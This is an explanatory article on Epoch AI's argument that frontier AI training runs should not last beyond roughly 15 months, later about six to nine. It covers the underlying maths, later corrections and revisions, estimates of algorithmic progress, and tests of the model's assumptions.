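# Epoch's argument that no AI training run should last beyond about 15 months

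## What does the argument say, and why could starting later be better?

According to the longest-training-run argument, a developer who trains one AI model for a very long time will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *The longest training run*, written for Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that collects data on AI. They concluded that training runs of large systems would likely last less than 14 to 15 months, a figure that Epoch AI lowered to about nine months in 2025. The argument assumes that chips and methods keep improving at something like their recent pace. The limit is economic, and a developer could physically train the same model for five years if the machines held out.

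According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models. When it launched as an organisation in 2022, it described its mission as clarifying when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. Training time matters to that forecast because longer training is one way to put more computation into a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, lists longer training alongside more chips and better chips as a source of growth in the scale of training.

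### Runs, compute and progress

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, in which chips process huge numbers of examples and adjust the model's internal values, called weights, so that it makes fewer mistakes. Run length is the calendar time this takes. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A thousand chips working for 100 days perform as many operations as 100 of the same chips working for 1,000 days. A developer who wants more compute can therefore buy more chips or run them for longer, and the question is how long a run can usefully last.

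Leading models are trained in two main stages. Pretraining gives the model its broad base of knowledge from text, images and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, in large part through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a correct solution to a maths problem, and penalises bad ones. Earlier gains in ability came largely from larger pretraining runs, but more recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when people use them.

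Two trends favor waiting before training. Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, rises as manufacturers bring out new chips. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, as researchers find better training methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a rate of algorithmic progress of about threefold a year, at which a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Effective compute, the number of FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them, combines both trends.

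### The basic model

Sevilla and colleagues first consider hardware alone. A developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline, T, and chooses only when to start training. At that time, S, the developer spends the whole sum on chips and trains on those same chips until the deadline.

Price-performance grows exponentially in the model, as H(t) = H₀ · e^(gt). Here H₀ is the starting level and g is the continuous growth rate per year, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Chips bought at S deliver H(S) operations per dollar per year, and they do so for T − S years. Compute per dollar is the product:

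F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises H(S) and shrinks T − S. To find the best moment, differentiate F with respect to S and set the result to zero:

H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

H(S) is never zero, so the bracket must be zero, which gives T − S = 1/g. The optimal run length, L, is therefore the reciprocal of the growth rate. It does not depend on the deadline, the budget or the starting quality of the chips.

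The growth rate comes from an earlier Epoch measurement. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu gathered data on 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training) released between 2006 and 2021, and Epoch AI reported that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Dividing ln 2 by 2.46 gives g ≈ 0.281, and so L ≈ 3.55 years.

If the developer delays the start by a month, the same money buys chips that are about 2.3 percent faster. In a planned run of ten years, the lost month is less than 1 percent of the training time, so the delay increases the total computation. In a planned run of one year, the lost month is more than 8 percent, so the delay reduces the total. The gain and loss balance at a run of about 43 months, which matches the earlier figure of 3.55 years.

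The article illustrates this with a budget of $1 billion, a deadline in 2030, and hardware that in 2022 provides 6.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar. Putting a few starting dates into the formula gives these results:

| Start of run | Run length | Speed per dollar (2022 = 1) | Compute by 2030 | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 years | 1.0 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 64% |
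| 2024 | 6 years | 1.8 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 85% |
| mid-2026 | 3.55 years | 3.5 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 100% |
| 2028 | 2 years | 5.4 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 87% |
| 2029 | 1 year | 7.2 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 58% |

A developer who starts immediately and trains for eight years ends up with over a third less compute than one who waits until mid-2026 to start. Even a developer who waits until 2028 ends up with considerably more compute than the eight-year run.

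The 3.55-year limit accounts only for better hardware. Better algorithms add their own growth rate to g, which shortens the limit to the headline figure of about 15 months. The hardware growth rate dates from 2022 and has changed since. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar, averaged over spending on AI chips, rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the same formula gives two and a half years for hardware alone.

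### How sharp is the optimum?

It is tempting to read the headline as saying that a sixteenth month of training would be wasted. The model implies nothing of the sort. Let x be the length of a run divided by the optimal length. Substituting x/g for the run length, and dividing by the compute of the optimal run, leaves a short expression for the share of the best result that a run achieves by the deadline:

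x · e^(1−x)

A run between two-thirds and one and a half times the optimal length gets more than 90 percent of the best result, and a run of half the optimal length gets 82 percent. Running too long causes a severe loss only far past the optimum. A run of double the optimal length gets 74 percent, and a run of triple the length gets 41 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, those among the largest at their release, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the 26 percent that a developer gives up by training for twice the optimal time equals about ten weeks of growth. A larger budget can also make up the difference. In the basic model, a lab with a budget 36 percent larger than its rivals' could train for twice the optimal time and still match them.

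So 1/g is at most a soft cap. If a run lasts longer than 1/g, the developer would have done better to start later, and the disadvantage grows gradually with each extra month.

Sevilla and colleagues nevertheless treat the optimum as a good upper bound, partly because most of what they left out favors shorter runs. Uncertainty about how fast chips and methods will improve is a reason not to tie up capital in long projects. Hardware also breaks, and bugs force developers to throw away half-finished runs. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook that Meta's engineers kept while training a model called OPT on a cluster of 128 machines, where they could not keep training going for more than a day or two at a stretch. A developer who cares about releasing early, and not only about compute per dollar, also has a reason to stop short of the optimum.

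They also appeal to competition among the many labs that start runs at different dates. In any given quarter, the new model with the most compute will tend to come from the lab whose run was closest to the optimal length, even if no lab consciously solved for 1/g. Labs that train for much shorter or longer "will be outclassed". If the models with the most compute are also the most impressive, the impressive models will not come from very long runs.

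The competition argument is stronger the more compute a lab loses by running too long. It is persuasive against a run of three times the optimal length, which forfeits more than half its compute. At one and a half times the optimum the loss is 9 percent, and ordinary differences in budget between labs could easily outweigh that. Epoch relies less on this argument for its most cautious conclusion, which is that at the rate of hardware improvement it had measured, notable models with runs of more than four years will probably not appear, at least while researchers are trying to get the most compute per dollar.

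### An older version of the result

Astronomers at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory had worked out the same trade-off two decades earlier. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked when a researcher with a big calculation should buy a computer. They assumed, following Moore's law, that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is sound.

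Their set-up turns Epoch's around. The amount of work is fixed, there is no deadline, and the researcher wants to finish as early as possible. Suppose the task would take N months on a machine bought today. After a wait of s months, the researcher can buy a faster machine on which it takes N · 2^(−s/18) months. The finishing date, counted from today, is therefore

s + N · 2^(−s/18)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives a run of 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, on the new machine. This is again 1/g, because a doubling every 18 months means a growth rate of (ln 2)/18 per month.

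In their example, a task would take 41.2 months on current hardware. A researcher who takes a year off first can then buy a machine almost 1.6 times as fast, which does the task in 26 months. The researcher finishes after about 38 months in total, 3.25 months sooner than a colleague who started on the first day. Waiting too long removes the advantage. If the task would take about 40 months on current hardware, someone who waits 25 months finishes at the same time as someone who started immediately.

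The two problems have the same answer because both depend on the same comparison. Waiting one more month makes the chips faster by a fraction g, which saves about g × L months of computing on a run of L months. The wait is worth it if it saves more than a month, which happens when L is longer than 1/g.

The astronomers' version is in one respect the better argument for an upper bound, because it allows sensible runs to be much shorter than 1/g but never longer. With the work fixed, any task that takes less than 26 months should start immediately, and a larger task should wait until faster machines have brought it down to 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues also reach this bound without assuming a fixed deadline, a premise of Epoch's model that is open to doubt. Ignoring the advice again does little harm, since the colleague who started the 41.2-month task on the first day needed less than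 a tenth more time than waiting would have taken.

A late starter caught up in the effort to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990. Craig Venter started a company in 1998 to do the same work with newer technology, and the two efforts finished a first draft at nearly the same time.

### Why run length matters for safety

When the 2022 article appeared, a reader asked why Epoch would publish it, since it might help developers time their runs better. Besiroglu replied that the result suggested nobody would surprise the world with highly capable models trained for years in secret, which seemed useful to know for people concerned about AI risk. He also thought the article revealed little to developers. The past runs he and his colleagues had examined were already close to the lengths their analysis favoured, and he thought it very likely that developers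 of large models had already optimised the length of their runs.

If the optimum is nine months, a secret three-year run is four times the optimal length. On the x · e^(1−x) curve, it ends with about a fifth of the effective compute that the same money would have bought in a well-timed run, unless the developer upgrades chips or methods along the way. Years of hidden training are therefore a poor way to get ahead of competitors who work in the open, but they remain possible for a government that is willing to spend five times as much.

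Run length also affects what inspectors could catch. If they visit data centres at intervals to check whether developers are following training rules, a short run can begin and end between two visits. A long run gives inspectors and the developer's own safety researchers more time to examine a model while it is still learning. A developer might try to avoid detection by spreading a forbidden run over fewer chips for longer. But Yonadav Shavit calculated in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that, if chips were inspected at random, this would lower the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because each chip would face more rounds of sampling.

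## Where does the figure of 15 months come from, and does it still stand?

The figure of 15 months comes from adding the growth rate of algorithms to that of chips in the basic model. The optimal run length becomes 1/(g_H + g_S), where g_H is the growth rate of hardware and g_S that of software. For the software rate, Sevilla and colleagues used a 2020 measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that computer vision algorithms had become 44 times as efficient in seven years. The natural logarithm of 44, divided by seven, gives a rate of 0.541 per year. Adding the hardware rate of 0.281 gives 0.822, and the reciprocal is 1.22 years, or 14.6 months.

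That calculation assumes a developer with a fixed sum to spend. In 2022, budgets were growing faster than either chips or algorithms were improving. Epoch had found that the compute in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, a growth rate of about 1.31 a year. Better hardware accounted for 0.281 of that, which left 1.03 for investment (g_I), meaning that spending nearly tripled each year. A developer who expects a much bigger budget next year has a further reason to wait.

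The article therefore contains several limits, which depend on what grows and on whether the developer can add new chips to a run that is already under way:

| What grows | Growth rates per year | Chips added mid-run? | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | Makes no difference | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, investment | 0.281, 1.03 | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, software | 0.281, 0.541 | Makes no difference | 1.2 years |
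| Hardware, software, investment | 0.281, 0.541, 1.03 | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware, investment | 0.281, 1.03 | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software, investment | 0.281, 0.541, 1.03 | No | 6.5 months |

A leading lab has improving chips and algorithms and a growing budget. The two rows that include all three give maximum lengths of 10.2 and 6.5 months, both well below 15.

### Adding chips during a run

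In the simpler scenarios, the developer buys every chip on the first day. A lab whose income is rising could instead pause the run, save the half-trained model, add newer machines and resume training. The equations don't account for any problems this switch might cause.

If a lab can add chips during a run and only hardware improves, a growing budget gives it no reason to delay. It can start now and spend new money on new chips when the money arrives. Waiting a month would only help with the money it already has, which would then buy better chips. The best time to start therefore depends only on how fast hardware improves.

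The algebra gives the same result. Let I(t) be the money available up to time t. A run that starts at S and ends at T then performs

H(S) · I(S) · (T − S) + ∫ H(u) · I′(u) · (T − u) du

operations, with the integral running from S to T. The first term is the work of the initial chips, and the integral is the work of the chips bought later. Differentiating with respect to S, dividing by H(S) · I(S) and writing L for T − S gives

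(g_H + g_I) · L − 1 − g_I · L = 0

The investment terms cancel, which leaves L = 1/g_H, or 3.6 years.

Algorithms are different, because a developer may have to settle on a training method at the start. If so, chips bought six months into the run will use a method that is already six months old. Delaying the start by a month improves the method for the whole run, including the work done by chips bought later. The faster the budget grows, the more of the total work those later chips do, and the more the developer gains by waiting.

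The original article missed this. It reasoned that adding chips cancels the effect of growing budgets, and so gave 1.2 years as the limit for developers who can upgrade during a run. In May 2026 Epoch added the missing case, which Sebastian DeLorenzo had worked out. The optimal length now solves this equation:

(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) · g_H · L + (g_S · g_I/(g_I + g_H)²) · (e^((g_I + g_H)·L) − 1) = 1

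The equation can't be solved for L algebraically, but a candidate value is easy to check. At the 2022 growth rates, when L is 0.849 years (10.2 months), the first term is 0.337 and the second is 0.663, which add up to 1. In a run of this length, the chips bought after the start perform about 40 percent of the computation.

If g_I is zero, the equation reduces to L = 1/(g_H + g_S), which gives the original 14.6 months. The headline figure is therefore correct for a developer with a flat budget, but even at 2022 rates it was too long for the fast-growing labs that train the largest models. In the same model, however, a lab that trained for 14.6 months would have ended up with only about 6 percent less effective compute than one that trained for 10.2 months.

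### The corrections

Epoch has edited the article three times. In September 2022 it fixed an error in the scenario with better hardware and growing investment. In June 2023, after Nick Gabrieli noticed a mistake, it fixed the scenario that adds better software. That calculation had used an investment rate of 3.84 rather than the 1.03 given a few paragraphs earlier, so the three rates added up to 4.66 instead of 1.85, and the limit came out at 2.52 months instead of 6.5. When Epoch made the first correction, it probably replaced the wrong rate in one calculation and missed it in the next. The third edit was the addition made in May 2026.

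Parts of the text still reflect the old numbers. The summary puts the limit at "less than 3 months" for developers who cannot upgrade their hardware, while the table below it gives 6.5 months. The conclusion gives a range that starts at 2.5 months. It also says that upgrading during a run raises the limit to between 1.2 and 3.6 years, which the new 10.2-month scenario contradicts. The copy that Sevilla and colleagues posted on the discussion forum LessWrong has only the first correction, and its table still shows 2.52 months.

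### The 2025 revision

In July 2025, Emberson and Edelman (2025) recalculated the limit for Epoch in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, using newer growth rates for the scenario in which both hardware and software improve. They assumed that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and price-performance rises 1.35-fold. These assumptions give growth rates of 1.10 and 0.30 and a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The original 14.6 months lies just outside that interval.

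Nearly all of the change comes from the estimate of algorithmic progress, which rose from 1.7-fold a year, based on Hernandez and Brown's measurement, to threefold. The hardware rate barely changed. Sevilla and colleagues had called algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model. They noted that their figure came from computer vision, not language models, and suspected that the true rate was higher and the limit shorter.

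The revision leaves out growing budgets. Epoch AI explained that budgets should matter less because developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. This is only partly right, because in the equation published ten months later, the budget still matters if the training method stays fixed. Using the 2025 rates and the 2022 investment rate of 1.03 in that equation gives about 6.6 months. This figure is calculated from Epoch's published rates and is not Epoch's own estimate.

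Another recent set of rates gives nearly the same limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that each year compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. These rates imply that a training run should last no more than about 6.5 months if the developer adds chips during the run, and five months if it does not.

The estimate of hardware progress has risen since the revision, but this hardly affects the limit. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the limit for a fixed budget is 8.0 months, or 8.5 and 7.5 months at the low and high ends of the interval. Hardware progress has been very uneven, however. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers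 moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The limit now depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers don't know well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates a two- to sixfold improvement a year. The limit would be 11 months at the low end of that range and five and a half months at the high end. Other recent estimates of the rate vary much more widely.

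Gundlach's 2026 paper *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives an estimate at the low end. It analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. The rules hold the data and the size of the model constant, so almost all of the gain comes from better methods. Combining the contest with earlier replications of the model GPT-2, Gundlach finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2 if better data and better use of it are counted. But the contest model has 124 million parameters (adjustable values), which is tiny by current standards, and Gundlach notes that the contest does not capture improvements that help more at larger scale.

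In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models of all sizes on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of ability. To estimate how much extra compute improves ability, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within each generation differ in size but share a training method. They attributed any frontier progress that extra compute could not explain to better algorithms. Their central estimate of this algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, but it is fragile, because the three Llama generations taken separately give fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold.

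Anson Ho, who also co-wrote the 2022 article, has since given a higher estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay, he guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. His guess includes gains from better data and post-training, and he warns that he might give a different number on another day.

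The highest estimates are for how quickly later models can match existing abilities with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates that the least compute any model had used to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its forecast for the following year is a fall of about twentyfold, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 200-fold.

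The table below converts these rates into run lengths, using hardware growth of 49 percent a year. The last column applies the 2026 equation with the 2022 investment rate, on the assumption that the lab adds chips as its budget grows. The run lengths are calculated from the published rates. Among the sources, only Emberson and Edelman estimate a limit on training time themselves.

| Source of the rate | Algorithmic progress per year | Limit, fixed budget | Limit, growing budget |
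|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, methods only | 1.6x | 13.8 months | 10.1 months |
| Gundlach, with data | 2.2x | 10.1 months | 7.7 months |
| Emberson and Edelman | 3x | 8.0 months | 6.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 5.5 months | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10x | 4.4 months | 3.8 months |
| MIRI | 20x | 3.5 months | 3.1 months |

According to Epoch AI, training costs now grow 3.5-fold a year. Using this newer investment rate would change the last column only slightly, lowering the 6.4 months in the third row to 6.1.

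At today's rate of hardware progress, the limit would be 15 months only if algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year, or 1.2-fold if budgets are growing. Every rate in the table is higher, so 15 months no longer stands as a current estimate.

A replacement is harder to choose. The relevant rate is how much a developer at the frontier gains by waiting, and none of these studies measures exactly that. MIRI's figure is probably too high, because a developer that is catching up can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This technique, called distillation, cuts the compute needed to match existing models, but as Ho points out, it does not help a lab reach abilities that no model has yet. Gundlach's figure is probably too low, because the contest model is so small.

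The efficiency gained from a new design can also depend on scale. Ho describes an experimental study, led by Gundlach, that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that compute. When labs adopt such a design and also train ever larger models, the measured rate of progress includes gains from their growth in scale, which a lab would not get simply by starting the same run later.

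The limit can change substantially depending on which efficiency gains are counted. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that Gundlach's experimental study found a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Without the changes whose benefit grows with scale, the gain is only 2.6-fold, or 9 percent a year. Using 9 percent as the rate of software progress would give a limit of about two years, but that rate excludes the transformer, which no frontier developer would do without.

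Tadepalli pools this low figure with three others to get about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the fall in compute needed to run a finished model, because the paper is about AI systems doing research, not about training them. The paper finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

For a frontier lab, this evidence seems to best support a rate between threefold and tenfold, which implies a limit of roughly four to eight months. The lower end relies heavily on Ho's informal guess. Much of the historical gain also came from two discoveries, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, so an average rate may overstate what a lab gains by waiting six months in which no such discovery is made.

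### How people misread the claim

A machine-written summary on LongtermWiki, an online reference work, attributes the limit to hardware failures and a shortage of data, but the calculation includes neither. Sevilla and colleagues mention failures only as an additional reason to keep runs short, and a shortage of data plays no part in their argument. Attributing the limit to failures wrongly suggests that more reliable hardware would lift it. The limit comes from the advantage of waiting, so more reliable hardware would leave it unchanged, while a slowdown in research would raise it.

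The article has more than one result, but the summary line beneath its title gives only the limit of 14 to 15 months. Anyone who quotes that limit is assuming a flat budget and the 2022 rate of algorithmic progress, perhaps without knowing it. The May 2026 edit added a scenario but kept the old growth rates, so the page looks more current than it is. Even the new figure of 10.2 months applies to 2022. With Emberson and Edelman's rates, the same equation gives 6.6 months.

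## Do the assumptions hold?

The developer in Epoch's model has a fixed deadline, buys chips for a single run, knows how fast chips and algorithms will improve, and doesn't change the training method during the run. Few real developers fit this description. Most of the differences make the best run shorter than 1/g, so 1/g still works as an upper limit. But a developer who can improve the method during a run, or who cannot get better chips, has reason to train for longer. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations here assume that each year price-performance rises 49 percent and algorithms become three times as efficient, which gives a limit of 8.0 months.

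### The deadline

Researchers rarely have to finish a model by a fixed date, and many would happily wait for a better result. Sevilla and colleagues reply that competition favors runs of near-optimal length, whatever each lab intends. Sevilla has since added that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing it late.

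That trade-off limits the length of a training run even without a deadline. A fifth month of training adds 25 percent to a model's compute, but a thirteenth adds only 8 percent. Rivals' effective compute grows at a rate G, so the developer's lead is greatest when 1/L equals G, where L is the length of the run in years. If rivals' compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and their algorithms improve threefold a year, G is ln 15, or 2.71, and the best time to stop is after 4.4 months.

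According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI could have waited another year in the hope of making GPT-5 a much larger model, but it was under intense market pressure to release something better. The GPT-5 it released in summer 2025 had less pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and relied on newer reasoning methods for the improvement.

Dropping the deadline therefore shortens the best run for a developer in a close race. A developer with no close rivals can take longer, but the astronomers' bound of 1/g still applies.

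### Chips that outlast the run

The basic model charges the full price of the chips to one run, as if they were worthless afterwards. In practice a developer can sell them or use them for the next project. Suppose their resale price falls exactly as fast as new chips improve. The run then costs only the loss in value, and for a given finishing date the compute per dollar is proportional to

L / (e^(g_H·L) − 1)

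This expression always falls as L rises, so a shorter run is always better and there is no longer an optimal length. With better algorithms included, a nine-month run yields about half as much effective compute per dollar as a three-month run. A developer doing the shorter run must buy almost three times as much hardware at the start, but gets most of the money back.

Sevilla and colleagues accept that their formula does not apply to a developer who rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity. Such a developer should wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on a huge number of chips. They think renting is probably more common than buying, but they did not study it much because they were interested in the largest runs.

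There are not enough chips to do a very large training run at the last minute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. To finish the same run in a week, OpenAI would have needed more than three million GPUs. A cloud company is unlikely to keep that many free for a one-week rental.

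Labs also use their chips for other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public, and the OpenAI figures for 2024 come from an earlier Epoch estimate. Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These estimates are rough. For example, excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12 percent.

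If spending is a fair guide to chip time, OpenAI could have done all its final training runs of 2024 in about five weeks by halting all its other research. With a fifth of its research chips, it would have needed nearly six months. So the length of a run depends heavily on how many experiments a lab is willing to postpone.

Epoch AI maintains that hardware progress still matters, because a developer that buys chips gives up the chance to buy better ones later. That is true of the purchase, but a lab that trains on chips it already owns gains only from better algorithms when it delays a run.

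### How far developers can split a run

Even with unlimited chips, a developer could not finish a large run in an afternoon. Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the chips process a batch of examples, exchange results and update the model's weights before the next step begins. With more chips, each has less arithmetic to do per step, and exchanging data takes up more of the time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month run larger than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use its chips inefficiently. The underlying paper, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), puts the threshold at about 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected the largest runs to reach in around three years.

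A second limit, the "latency wall", comes from the minimum time a signal takes to pass between chips. In Epoch AI's example, a model has 120 layers, and each training step requires 480 sequential exchanges. Each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, and about 1.8 billion steps fit into three months. If each step covers 4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the model needs 20 tokens per parameter, it can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size would take roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

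With the batch size and number of layers held constant, this maximum grows with the square of the run length, because a larger model needs more tokens as well as more arithmetic for each one. The example therefore gives a maximum of about 10²⁹ FLOP for a run of one week and 2 × 10²⁷ for a run of one day. Latency alone would not have ruled out a one-day version of the run that You described, but the supply of chips and the waste from moving data between them would have.

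Developers can take fewer steps by using larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra examples help less. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that when OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2, a batch eight times as large, with proportionally more machines, made early training only about 2.5 times as fast. The faster run used over three times as much machine time to reach the same skill. Larger language models may train efficiently with larger batches. Using a measurement by Zhang and colleagues of how batch sizes can grow, Epoch AI calculates that serious waste might not begin until training runs reach 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

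These limits set a minimum length for the largest runs, and the minimum rises as developers use more compute. Resale and renting give developers a reason to shorten runs, but only down to that minimum.

### Uneven progress

New generations of chips arrive every one to two years, so a developer who postpones a six-month run by two months will usually train on the same chips and finish two months later.

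Sevilla and colleagues reply that uneven releases would sometimes shift the best run length by a few months without changing the main conclusions. For example, leaving algorithms aside, suppose a developer has a deadline in twelve months and chips twice as fast are on the way. If the chips arrive in five months, the remaining seven months on them equal fourteen on the old ones, so the developer should wait. If they arrive in seven months, the remaining five equal only ten, so the developer should start now.

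Uneven hardware progress can't change the limit much, because hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the combined growth rate. Even if a developer expects no better chips before the deadline, the limit rises only from 8.0 to 10.9 months. However, algorithms also improve unevenly, and their breakthroughs are harder to predict than chip releases.

The model gives some support to Epoch's point that uncertainty favours shorter runs. Suppose a developer with a deadline in 18 months thinks algorithms are equally likely to improve twofold or sixfold a year. At the geometric mean of those rates, the best run lasts 7.3 months. But to maximise expected effective compute, the developer should train for only 6.3 months, because waiting gains more if progress is fast than it loses if progress is slow. However, uncertainty can also favour an early start, because a developer who waits for a particular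 chip loses training time for nothing if the chip arrives late.

### Improving a model during the run

Sevilla and colleagues tentatively assume that a run keeps the method it starts with, writing that the method "might be more or less fixed" at the beginning. If a developer who pauses a run to add chips can also adopt better methods then, a run that starts early may not fall as far behind those that start later.

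Suppose instead that every new method works on a half-trained model as well as on a new one, and that the developer adopts it immediately. The optimal run length becomes

L = ln(1 + g_S/g_H) / g_S

This gives about 14.5 months instead of 8.0, and the result is the same for a growing budget if the developer can add chips. Training length is still limited because better methods make the last months of training the most productive, and a developer who starts later does that work on better chips.

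OpenAI's Dota 2 project tested how well such upgrades work in practice. Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. The system, OpenAI Five, learned mainly by playing against itself, and it beat the world champions in April 2019. During the ten months of training, OpenAI kept changing the neural network and the training process, and added parts of the game that it had left out at first. The game's publisher, Valve, also kept changing the rules.

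To avoid restarting training after each change, Berner and colleagues developed a technique they called surgery. They converted the old network into one that fitted the new set-up and, where possible, behaved exactly as before, then continued training. If they widened a layer or added an input, they set the new weights so that the network initially chose the same actions. They performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks. Without them, the system could not have played the champions on the current version of the game, which the team adopted only eight days before the match.

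Berner and colleagues afterwards trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final version of the game, the network and the code. OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. Rerun used about 150, roughly 20 percent as much, and won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when they stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill despite all its upgrades. They give Rerun's dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, but also write that it took two months.

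A run that started later, with better methods, overtook a much longer one using a fifth of the compute, which is close to a direct demonstration of Epoch's argument. The result also suggests that upgrading a system during training doesn't fully replace starting again. But the fivefold saving is not a clean measure of algorithmic progress, because the earlier system spent much of its training on older versions of the game and on experiments with its settings.

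OpenAI could not have trained Rerun first, because the final version of the game did not exist when OpenAI Five began training, and the team found the final network and settings by working on OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues estimate that starting from scratch after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. They see little need for surgery when developers understand the task from the start, but think it clearly helps when the task is new and still changing.

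In Epoch's model, progress continues while a developer waits to start a run. In the Dota 2 project, however, the long run itself produced much of the progress. Language model developers now seem to make more of their progress through separate experiments, which would fit Denain and Wu's finding that final runs account for a small share of spending. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said a lab should be sure it has the right algorithms before it commits to a large run. A lab that works this way can keep learning from experiments while it delays its large run.

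Language model developers both upgrade old models and train new ones from scratch. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, in a model it had already trained. The company first trained only a small new component, on 2.1 billion tokens, and then the whole model on 944 billion more. The upgraded model performed about as well as before and was much cheaper to run on long texts.

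For its next generation, DeepSeek changed more of the design, including the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the algorithm that updates the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes new pretraining on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, about 35 times as many as the earlier upgrade needed. Before post-training, the smaller of the two new models beat the upgraded old one on most of DeepSeek's tests, though the more efficient design may not be the only reason. DeepSeek evidently needed relatively little training to change one component of an existing model, but the broad redesign led it to train a new one.

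Experiments suggest that old models become harder to improve. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) describe over 450 runs in which they trained small models, then trained them further on new data or after enlarging them. Models with more initial training started the second stage ahead but gained less from each increase in further training. In one comparison, they doubled the size of a 500-million-parameter model and compared it with a new one-billion-parameter model. The enlarged model was better after a short second stage, but the new one eventually overtook it, even though the comparison left out the compute used for the enlarged model's earlier training. These models are tiny by current standards, so the point at which a frontier lab should start again remains unknown.

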